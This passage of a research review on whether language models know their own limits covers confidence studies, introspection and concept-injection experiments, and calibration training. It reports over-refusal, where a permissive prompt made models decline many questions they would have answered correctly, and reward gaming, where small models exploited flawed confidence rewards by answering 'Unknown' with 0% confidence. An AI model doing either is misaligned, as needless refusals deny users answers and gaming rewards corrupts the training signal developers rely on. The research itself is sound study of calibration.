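A model could share most of its confidence with other models and still have a little knowledge of its own. To look for this, Moran and Whiting took the models two at a time. For each question, they subtracted model B's answer about its confidence from model A's, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and did the same for their results:

$$x = \text{confidence}_A - \text{confidence}_B, \qquad y = \text{success}_A - \text{success}_B$$

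They then calculated Kendall's τ ("tau"), a rank correlation between *x* and *y*. It is 1 if the more confident model always does better, and 0 if differences in confidence don't help predict which model will do better.

The average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on the harder mathematics set. These values are too large to be chance, but they still exaggerate how much the models know about themselves. Suppose a strong model answers every question correctly and always says yes when asked if it can, while a weak model can answer only the easy half and says yes only to those. Whenever their confidence differs, the strong model is more confident and does better, so τ is 1. But neither model has relied on knowing which particular questions suit it. The weak model needs only a general sense of difficulty and a suitable cut-off.

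This can't happen between two models that are equally accurate, so Moran and Whiting repeated the calculation for pairs with similar accuracy. On five of the six benchmarks the effect disappeared. When Claude said it could answer a question and Gemini said it could not, that was not evidence that Claude would do better.

In another check, they shuffled the questions so that the two models in a pair were compared on different questions, while each model's confidence stayed matched to its own result. τ rose well above its value without shuffling on every benchmark except the easier mathematics set. It would not have changed if the models' self-assessments had been independent of each other. When two models face the same question, most of what can be learned about one model's chances of success from its own confidence can also be learned from the other's.

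On the easier mathematics set, the average τ was 0.072 and did not fall when the researchers compared equally accurate models. But nearly all of the effect came from pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, where the median was 0.129. The reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could, a flaw that also affects other tests of prospective confidence. The effect was not significant between two reasoning models. Moran and Whiting conclude that the exception reflects calculation rather than self-knowledge. It may also mean that a reasoning model can tell from its attempt that it can reach an answer, but not whether that answer is more likely to be right than the answer of another model that has also tried.

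The study would miss some kinds of self-knowledge. A model that is 95% sure and one that is 60% sure will both say yes, so the test can't detect the difference between them. Moran and Whiting had a fair reason for choosing yes-or-no answers, which is that different companies' models use percentages differently. Removing the passages from SQuAD may also have left some questions ambiguous, and no model can know in advance how a marker will interpret them. Finally, the study covers only what models say about their confidence, and their internal states might contain more self-knowledge than they report.

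### Unused evidence in the reasoning

Moran and Whiting found some evidence that models produce more information about their chances than their verdicts reveal. They picked a typical model for each benchmark, asked it 20 times whether it could answer each question, and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. They compared this with the average verdict of all the models. They also built a simple classifier that counted features of the question and of the text the model wrote while considering it, such as its length and words like "maybe", "wait", "stuck" and "guess". This table gives the AUROC of each method for predicting the model's success:

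| Benchmark | Model | Own verdict | All models' verdicts | Question text only | Question and reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (law) | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| MATH (easier mathematics) | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| SciCode (programming) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
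| Omni-MATH (harder mathematics) | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The classifier predicted success better than the model's own verdict did on law, academic subjects and the easier mathematics. On SQuAD, it did so for one of the two models. The law result is the most striking because Gemini Flash's verdict was no better than chance, but the words it used in reaching that verdict were fairly informative. The comparison slightly favors the classifier, because the researchers fitted it to questions with known results and the model had no such feedback. But the classifier is very crude, so a better one would probably find more information in the wording.

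The average verdict of all the models matched or beat the model's own verdict in every row. Similarly, the rate at which people in general recall each answer has been found to predict a person's memory better than the person does. Averaging also reduces noise, so a model's own verdict may still contain information specific to that model. Still, someone predicting whether Claude 3 Haiku would answer a general-knowledge question would do better to poll all the models than to ask Haiku alone.

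### Models can learn to predict their own behavior

Other researchers have looked for privileged access, meaning information about a model that the model can use and an outsider can't. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues set a demanding standard, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. A model that infers its temperature setting is high because its own writing looks erratic would not meet this standard, since anyone else who read the writing could reach the same conclusion. They found that models could appear to introspect about their temperature while failing this standard.

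The best evidence for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models to predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations. For example, a model might be given the start of a sentence and asked for the second letter of its continuation, or asked whether it would choose the more profitable of two business decisions. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the actual task in a separate conversation and compared its behavior with its prediction.

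Before training, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behavior. On new kinds of task, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o should have done at least as well as Llama if only the examples mattered. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. More examples probably would not have helped GPT-4o match Llama's predictions of itself, because GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

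Memorized examples don't easily explain two further results. The training examples contained only each model's most likely response, but the models also learned something about how often they would give other responses. When asked to name an animal, a model might say "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, so it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. Training Llama on its own behavior cut its average error in predicting these percentages from 23.0 to 8.7, while training another model on Llama's behavior cut the error only to 21.3. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about hypothetical behavior. GPT-4o's predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7%.

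Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may internally compute the response it would give, then read off the second letter without writing the response down. This would explain why the models failed to predict the length of their responses or the name of the main character in a story they would write, since they can't compute a whole story before producing the first word. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama correctly predicted its own behavior 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's behavior 76.5% of the time.

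If this mechanism is right, the models have information that others lack, but it is about what they will say, not whether it is true. A model could correctly predict that it will give 14 March 1861 as the botanist's birthday without being able to tell whether the date is right. The two are connected, though, because a model whose computation produced a dozen dates with similar probabilities could conclude that it was guessing. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tried a more direct version of the test by comparing how well models predicted their own knowledge with how well other models predicted it. Binder and colleagues describe those results as mixed but generally positive, although the models were far weaker than today's.

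The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Moran and Whiting asked ordinary models about their competence. Binder and colleagues trained models to answer questions about their own behavior, and found that the models had almost no ability to do so before the training. A model could have useful information about itself and never use it unless a developer trains it to.

### Acting on confidence without stating it

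Chatbots learn from a lot of human writing about doubt and self-awareness, so they can sound introspective without examining anything. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoided this problem by borrowing the opt-out from the animal experiments. Ackerman first recorded how well models answered two sets of questions, one on science and one on facts, in both multiple-choice and short-answer form. Then, in the Delegate Game, each model saw the same questions again and could answer each one or pass it to a teammate. The model had already seen how well the teammate did on other questions of the same kind, and its goal was to maximize the team's score.

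A model that knows what it knows should pass on the questions it got wrong in the first test. But a model could also do this by noticing that a question is long or full of symbols. Ackerman therefore measured how closely each model's decisions to answer or pass matched its earlier results after controlling for subject, length, share of symbols and similar features. These included human difficulty ratings for the science questions and, for some models, the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

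Many of the models still showed a significant effect, and newer models tended to show a larger one. But the largest correlation among 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3, so the model's earlier results explained only about 9% of the remaining variation. Few models showed the effect on all four sets. When Ackerman replaced the earlier results with the spread of the model's token probabilities across the multiple-choice options, the best correlation rose to nearly 0.5. This suggests that the models were using something related to those probabilities, though not very efficiently. Some models hardly ever handed a question to their teammate, even when the teammate had been right every time, so a reluctance to delegate may have hidden some of what they knew.

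The study doesn't show whether that knowledge was specific to each model, because Ackerman did not control for how well other language models did on each question. A sense of what is hard for language models in general, like the one Moran and Whiting found, could account for part of the remaining correlation. The token probabilities have the same weakness, because questions that make one model uncertain may make others uncertain too. A researcher could test this fairly easily by adding the other models' results to the calculation.

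Ackerman's second game tested whether models can anticipate their own answers. He showed a model a multiple-choice question it had already answered, without showing its answer, then told it that the answer had been wrong and asked it to choose a different one. To follow this instruction, the model had to work out what it would have said. Since any change in the prompt can change an answer, Ackerman compared this with a neutral version, in which he told the model that its earlier response had been lost and asked it to choose again.

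Several recent models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong. An early report on the two games, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, considers whether there could be a simpler explanation. A model might pick at random, pick an implausible option, or become more erratic. But when GPT-4o changed its answer to a factual question, it moved to the option it had originally ranked second 73% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if it had chosen at random among the other three. Its probabilities were also more concentrated than in the original test, so it had not become more erratic. The probabilities of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 were more spread out, which is consistent with more erratic answering. Ackerman's final results were similar. The effects were modest, and only the GPT models' success could not be explained by any of the simpler explanations that Ackerman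 tested.

### A familiar name can trigger a false answer

Researchers can also look inside a model for the source of its confidence. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions earlier work on circuits that distinguish known from unknown names. Researchers at Anthropic traced one of these circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They found that questions activate, by default, internal patterns that push the model toward saying it can't answer. When a name appeared often in the model's training data, patterns that respond to familiar names suppress this default and allow the model to answer.

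For an invented person called Michael Batkin, the default stayed active and the model declined to say what sport he played. When the researchers artificially activated the patterns for familiar names, the model answered that he played chess. This had switched off the default against answering without giving the model any more information about him.

Recalling a fact and recognizing a name depend on different parts of the model, so a name can be familiar when the fact is missing. The model recognized the name of Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, but when the Anthropic team asked for one of his papers, it named a famous paper by other people. People who name Sydney as Australia's capital make a similar mistake. Likewise, if the botanist's name appears in hundreds of plant lists but the birthday appears nowhere, the model may recognize the name and invent a date.

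This circuit might also help explain why models have a similar sense of what is difficult. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so most models recognize the same names. The signal still varies slightly between models because it depends on each model's training text. But it reflects familiarity with the name rather than knowledge of the fact, so it would be least reliable when a question about a famous person concerns something other than what they are famous for.

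### Can a model detect an injected thought?

Lindsey tested more directly whether models can report on their internal states, using a method called concept injection, which artificially changes a state and checks whether the model notices. Lindsey recorded the model's internal activity as it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for many other words. The difference is a list of numbers that represents the concept of bread. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its mind, added those numbers to its internal activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

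Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best. When Lindsey injected a concept at the best strength, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the concept, so it could not have noticed the concept by reading its own reply. The injections didn't simply make it say yes, since they didn't increase its yes answers to unrelated questions.

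An injected concept can affect a model's words without the model reporting it. In one trial, Lindsey injected the concept of the ocean, and the model denied detecting anything but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". In another version of the test, Lindsey didn't explain the set-up and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual. Just two of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

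Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model knows that an answer is its own. Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity from before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. Its judgment therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on whether the word fitted the conversation.

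Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could pass the injection test without monitoring its own states. They require evidence of privileged access and of what they call second-order computation, in which the model represents something *about* its state and does not merely respond to it. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the internal numbers get too large would detect many injections, but nobody would say it introspects. Carruthers and Williams made much the same objection to the animal experiments.

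To test this, Singh and colleagues added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. A model that could specifically detect injections should not report one here. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, with few false alarms on ordinary trials, and Llama detected injections considerably more often than Claude had. But both models also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt had changed. When the researchers let them choose between "altered prompt", "injected thought" and "neither", Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "neither". Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting only that something is unusual.

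They also examined experiments in which a model learns to predict labels that researchers have derived from its internal states. In one, the labels described how strongly the model would favor its own knowledge over a false claim in the prompt, such as that Rome is the capital of France. A small classifier that saw only the two names, "France" and "Rome", predicted these labels at least as well as the models did. For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier was right 57% of the time, compared with 48% for the model itself. The model's success therefore didn't require access to its internal states, even though the labels came from them.

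Singh and colleagues' criticism counts strongly against the claim that models recognize injections, but less against the idea that they monitor their states at all. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, a system might notice what it is thinking about without knowing where the thought came from. A person who keeps thinking about bread may not know whether the cause is hunger or the smell of a bakery. Singh and colleagues also couldn't repeat the experiment on the Claude models, because only Anthropic can alter those models' internal activity. A general sense that something is unusual could still help a model recognize when a task is beyond its abilities, whether or not that sense counts as introspection.

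Some of the difficulty may lie in getting models to report what they detect. *Latent Introspection* describes a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model whose replies denied injections, although its internal activity contained a clear signal of them. The signal faded in the last layers. As with the telling words in Moran and Whiting's reasoning texts, the model had information that its answers did not reflect. When the researchers gave it accurate information about how introspection in AI might work, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

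Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated the main injection experiments on a wide range of models and found the results "fairly messy". Shiller also tested several explanations that don't involve introspection and examined how models' habit of denying that they have mental states affects their replies. These factors could account for much of the apparent introspection in models that outsiders can examine. Shiller argues that it is now up to researchers inside the leading companies to show that their models are different. That seems reasonable, since the most promising results come from models that nobody else can test.

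### Models that underrate themselves

Knowing one's general level of ability should be easier than knowing whether a particular answer is right. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports a quick experiment in which recent models did badly at this too. Without the background instructions that normally identify them, Claude and ChatGPT models could identify their family, but not their version or whether they were small or large. They also underestimated their capabilities. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, and Haiku 5.5, from its smallest line, gave similar estimates of their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

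This is consistent with the evidence that models are overconfident, because a model may believe that it is about as capable as the models of 2024 and still be 95% sure of each answer it gives. The belief might also partly explain why some agents expect tasks to take several times as long as they do. Variengien suggests that models form their view of themselves mainly from text about earlier AI systems, and that they seem to remember nothing of the millions of hard tasks they solved in training. If so, they judge their overall ability by what is typical of models in general, much as they seem to judge single questions.

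Variengien also let the models search the web and write programs to test their own abilities, but they barely changed their estimates. When they did, it was mostly because they had discovered how recent their training data was and concluded that they were newer models than they had thought. Anyone who knew the date of the training data could have concluded the same without testing the model.

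## Can a system be trained to know its limits, and does the skill carry over?

Training can make a language model's confidence much more accurate, but the improvement is largest on questions similar to those in the training data. On unfamiliar questions, a trained model's confidence seems to reflect mainly how consistently the model would give the same answer, so it stays high when the model makes the same mistake every time. Ordinary training makes the problem worse because it rewards guessing.

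### Why models learn to guess

Companies train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the simplest scheme, a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, a guess scores *p* on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore has a higher average score than declining whenever the model has any chance of being right.

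*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) traces the problem to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model will get at least roughly 20% of the birthdays it gives wrong.

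Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but most benchmarks would then give it a lower score. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini declined often and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also had four leading models of late 2025 answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors, but their accuracy fell because some of the answers they withheld were right, so a developer who compared models by accuracy alone would have rejected the change.

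The remedy is to penalize mistakes, as Terven and colleagues' scoring rule does. On Kalai and colleagues' scale, a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence threshold. These are Terven and colleagues' scores divided by 1 − *t*, so a model with probability *p* of being right earns (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*) on average by answering, and answering still beats declining only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while a model with a 60% chance loses an average of 0.6 points and should decline. Giving 75% credit for "I don't know" and no penalty for mistakes creates the same incentive.

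Kalai and colleagues want examiners to state the scoring rule in each question. When they did this themselves, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, presumably because it now guessed when the rule favored guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the work, recommends adding such rules to the tests that developers already compete on, because developers can easily ignore a separate test of honesty.

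### Training a model to decline

Developers can also use this kind of scoring as the reward in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward matters, because a model that earns 0.9 for declining and 1 for a right answer should decline whenever it is less than 90% sure of its answer.

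A penalty gives the model a reason to decline when *p* is low, but it doesn't reveal what *p* is. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, with penalties that varied with the threshold in the prompt. They ran four versions of the training three times each, and none of the changes they compared produced a consistent gain. Each run used only 504 questions, so more training might have worked.

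They had more success when they left the model unchanged and trained a separate copy to judge its answers. On trivia questions, this system answered 30.9% of the questions and got 14.5% of those answers wrong. Using the original model's own confidence scores, corrected for overconfidence, it answered 20.2% and got 23.0% of those wrong. But on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the judge's average score was below zero. It still beat the original confidence scores, but declining every question would have been better. The result may look worse than it was because the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched the answer key.

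### Rewarding honest confidence

A stated confidence is more useful than a bare refusal, because each user can apply their own threshold to it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write a confidence *q* after each answer and gave it the reward

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong answer with 90% confidence loses 0.81, and a wrong answer with 10% confidence loses only 0.01. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average reward is

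$$p\,[1 - (1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. An honest model then has an expected score of *p*², which rises with *p*, so it also scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If there is a 30% chance that the botanist was born on one date and a 10% chance of another, the expected score is 0.09 for the first date and 0.01 for the second.

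The reward for correct answers is essential because, with only the squared-error penalty, a model could get the maximum score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as a birthday in the year 3000, with 0% confidence.

A logarithmic penalty fails in a similar way, even with the reward for being right. At stated confidence *q*, a right answer earns 1 + ln *q* and a wrong one earns ln(1 − *q*). Honest confidence is still the best report for any given answer, but at low confidence the model earns less for being right than for being wrong. At 10%, for example, a right answer earns 1 + ln 0.1 = −1.30 and a wrong one earns ln 0.9 = −0.11. This happens because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, whereas the squared penalty never exceeds the 1 point for being right.

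The table shows what a model with honest confidence earns on average under four rules:

| Chance of being right | Correctness minus squared error | Correctness minus twice the squared error | Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | Squared-error penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
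| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.09 |

The deliberately wrong birthday with 0% confidence scores 0 under every rule, so a model gains by giving it wherever the table shows a negative number. With the logarithmic penalty, this happens when the chance of being right is below about 65%.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that small models do learn to exploit such rules. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed:

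| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 21% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53% | 10% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20% | 2% |

By the end of training, the model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with 0% confidence. That is a sensible reply to a question it can't answer, but the model also lost two-thirds of its right answers on easy questions, so it was often giving up needlessly. On one set of mathematics problems, the two flawed rules reduced accuracy to about zero at every level of difficulty. On another set they did little harm, so a developer could test a flawed rule and not notice the problem. Shrinking the logarithmic penalty to about a fifth of its size prevented the problem, because a right answer is then rewarded at any confidence above 0.5%.

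Tan and colleagues also prove that rewards for confidence and penalties at a threshold are two forms of the same thing. A model that states 70% confidence is in effect agreeing to answer at every threshold below 70% and to decline at every threshold above it. If we spread the thresholds evenly between 0 and 1, score each one by Terven and colleagues' rule and double the average, a right and a wrong answer earn

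$$2\int_0^q (1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2, \qquad -2\int_0^q t\,dt = -q^2$$

which is exactly Damani and colleagues' reward. A developer can give some thresholds more weight than others to make overconfidence cost more than underconfidence, or less. The models Tan and colleagues trained mostly shifted in the intended direction.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 several-paragraph questions of the same kind, then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. They compared it with a model trained only for correctness, both alone and with a separate classifier that judged that model's answers.

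| Version of the model | Similar questions: accuracy, calibration error, AUROC | Unfamiliar questions: accuracy, calibration error, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40%, 0.53, 0.54 | 53%, 0.40, 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63%, 0.37, 0.50 | 54%, 0.46, 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness only, plus classifier | 63%, 0.07, 0.66 | 54%, 0.24, 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62%, 0.03, 0.69 | 56%, 0.21, 0.68 |

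Training for correctness alone made calibration on unfamiliar questions worse. The confidence reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on questions similar to those in training, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions the error was seven times as large, but less than half the error after training for correctness alone.

AUROC hardly fell, so the model could still rank its answers on unfamiliar questions about as well as on similar ones, but its percentages were off. As with System B, someone with a record of the model's past results could correct them, but in a new situation nobody has that record yet. The ranking can also get worse. When Damani and colleagues trained the model on mathematics and tested it on other subjects, AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.60 and calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.25.

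To improve on this, Damani and colleagues had the model imitate 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, before the mathematics training. This reduced the calibration error on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on them fell from 51% to 44%, below the model's score of 48% before any of this training. The imitation may have caused the model to lose some of its earlier knowledge.

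Researchers have continued to modify the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the squared-error reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses as it reasons. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that having a model write its confidence as text has its own drawbacks, and proposes a readout of confidence that developers can train more directly.

### Is a better prompt enough?

Prompting requires far fewer resources than training, and it can be used on models that only their developers can retrain. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained for correctness to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on similar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

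Other prompts aim to change when a model declines. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested one that asks for a confidence, lists principles such as honesty and humility, and announces the stakes: 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Answering earns 2*p* − 1 on average, which is more than 0.4 only when *p* is above 70%. Afterwards they made the model answer the questions it had declined, which showed which of its refusals were needless. GPT-5 mini gave these results on questions about obscure facts:

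| Prompt | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Errors avoided by declining | Right answers lost by declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% | 5% | 1% |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22% | 88% | 53% |
| Stakes, confidence and principles | 56% | 36% | 64% | 19% |

A prompt that only allowed the model to say "I don't know" made it withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right. The same prompt made Llama 3 8B decline 99.8% of the questions. The fuller prompt avoided most of these needless refusals, and stating the payoff for declining improved the model's choices more than the prompt's other parts did.

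Still, GPT-5 mini didn't follow the stakes closely. Of the answers it gave, 36% were wrong, but fewer than 30% would have been if it had answered only when its chance of being right was above 70%. It may have overestimated its chances or given the payoffs too little weight. For this model, Zong and colleagues got slightly better results by ranking the answers by stated confidence and keeping the same number from the top, which left 32% wrong. Their prompt did better than this ranking on the other two models they tested.

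These results fit DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's finding that agents choose better between acting and asking when the prompt states the penalties. Stating the stakes can correct a threshold that is too low or too high, but the model still has to estimate *p* itself.

### What a model learns when it learns to predict its accuracy

Liu and colleagues say in their survey that two questions are open, namely how far training can improve metacognition in language models and whether the resulting skill is general or specific to a task. The best evidence so far comes from *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026), which found that models learn one general skill and one task-specific skill.

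The researchers trained ten small open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and each had four or ten options. The models answered without writing out their reasoning, so the researchers could read the probability of each option directly. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option. For each model, they then trained a modified copy with a probe to predict that accuracy before the original model answered. The copy received only the question and its options.

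Yax and colleagues kept whole topics out of the training, such as philosophy, ophthalmology and multiplication by a single digit. On these topics, the confidence that untrained models stated as written percentages had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, confidence measured with a probe had a correlation of 0.73, and the correlation had risen for every model on every set of questions. Because the two measurement methods differ, this comparison somewhat overstates the effect of training.

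The researchers then checked whether the predictions followed accuracy or answer consistency. They measured consistency by how far the model's probability was concentrated on one option:

$$\text{Consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln M}$$

where *p_i* is the probability of option *i* and *M* is the number of options. It is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

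One of the arithmetic questions could be "What is 48213 × 87?" The wrong options differ from the right one only in their middle digits, so a model can't find the answer by checking the size of the number or its last digit. Suppose a model responds in one of these two ways:

| Option | Probability if the model is consistently right | Probability if the model is consistently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4,194,531 (right) | 97% | 1% |
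| 4,194,831 | 1% | 97% |
| 4,134,231 | 1% | 1% |
| 4,164,531 | 1% | 1% |
| **Accuracy** | **0.97** | **0.01** |
| **Consistency** | **0.88** | **0.88** |

A confidence based on consistency is the same in both columns.

Confidence based on consistency can still be well calibrated. Suppose a model answers 100 training questions with a consistency of 0.88, and its favorite option is right on 80 of them. It answers those 80 correctly 97% of the time and the other 20 correctly 1% of the time, so its average accuracy is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 78%. It should therefore learn to give all 100 questions 78% confidence, which is right on average but far too high for the 20 it almost always gets wrong. In a new field, the favorite option might be right on only 40 of 100 such questions. The average accuracy would be about 39%, but the model would still give 78% confidence.

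The trained models behaved much like this on topics far from their training. When Yax and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions and tested it on unseen medical topics, its confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It was often highly confident on questions where it consistently chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the score expected from random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was lower.

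On arithmetic the pattern was reversed, and confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The held-out topic, multiplication by a single digit, wasn't really new because it closely resembles the other sums in the training set. When the researchers tested the models trained on arithmetic on medical and academic questions, the models' confidence followed consistency there too. Confidence followed consistency more closely on questions that were less similar to their 100 nearest neighbors in the training set.

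The models' confidence also began to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later. It tracked consistency across subjects, but on the medical and academic sets it tracked accuracy only for questions the models had trained on. On those sets, it didn't show which new questions they would get wrong.

Yax and colleagues compare the early skill to first-person knowledge, because it depends on the model's own internal state, and the later skill to third-person knowledge, which an outsider could gain from a record of the model's results. When they moved the probe from the last layer to the middle of the network, its predictions still followed consistency, so it was not merely reading the finished answer.

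This doesn't show that the trained models have individuated metacognition, because Yax and colleagues didn't test whether a model's predictions fit its own answers better than another model's answers. Some of what the probe learned could be the shared sense of difficulty that Moran and Whiting found.

### What carries over to a new situation

Confidence based on consistency is useful in some new situations and misleading in others. A program that pays a company's invoices may calculate a different amount on each attempt if it has never handled a partial refund in a foreign currency. Its confidence would then be low, and it could ask for help. But if the government has raised the sales tax, the program may apply the old rate every time, and its confidence would stay high. Training it on its past results wouldn't reveal the problem until those results included invoices from after the change.

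Yax and colleagues suggest that no amount of training may fully solve this. A model learns false claims from its training text along with true ones, and a false claim learned as firmly as a true one produces the same internal signal. People may have a similar limitation. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Caziot and Mamassian, in which people's confidence about what they had seen reflected their consistency more closely than their accuracy. But two claims learned equally firmly can still differ in what else the model has learned about them. A model that favors Sydney as Australia's capital may also have learned that people often make this mistake, and a larger model is more likely to have learned it.

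The evidence from the ten models may therefore not apply to the strongest systems of late 2026. Yax and colleagues' models were small, and the researchers had compressed them to fit on a single chip. Multiple-choice questions also leave out most of what people ask chatbots to do, and the models couldn't check their answers because they didn't write out their reasoning. A model that worked through 48213 × 87 digit by digit might well have found its mistake.

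Reasoning doesn't remove the problem entirely, though. Damani and colleagues' model wrote out its reasoning and an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same unfamiliar question, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

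## Why might new situations require metacognition?

In a new situation, the rules a system has learned may conflict, lack the information they need, or stop working. Something then has to decide which rule to trust, or whether to act at all, and metacognition is an obvious candidate. A short mathematical argument partly supports this. If training doesn't settle what to do, a system that has to act may be wrong at least half the time, and it can avoid this only by declining. But declining requires only a way to notice unfamiliar cases and hold back, which doesn't require the system to assess itself.

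### Managing rules of thumb

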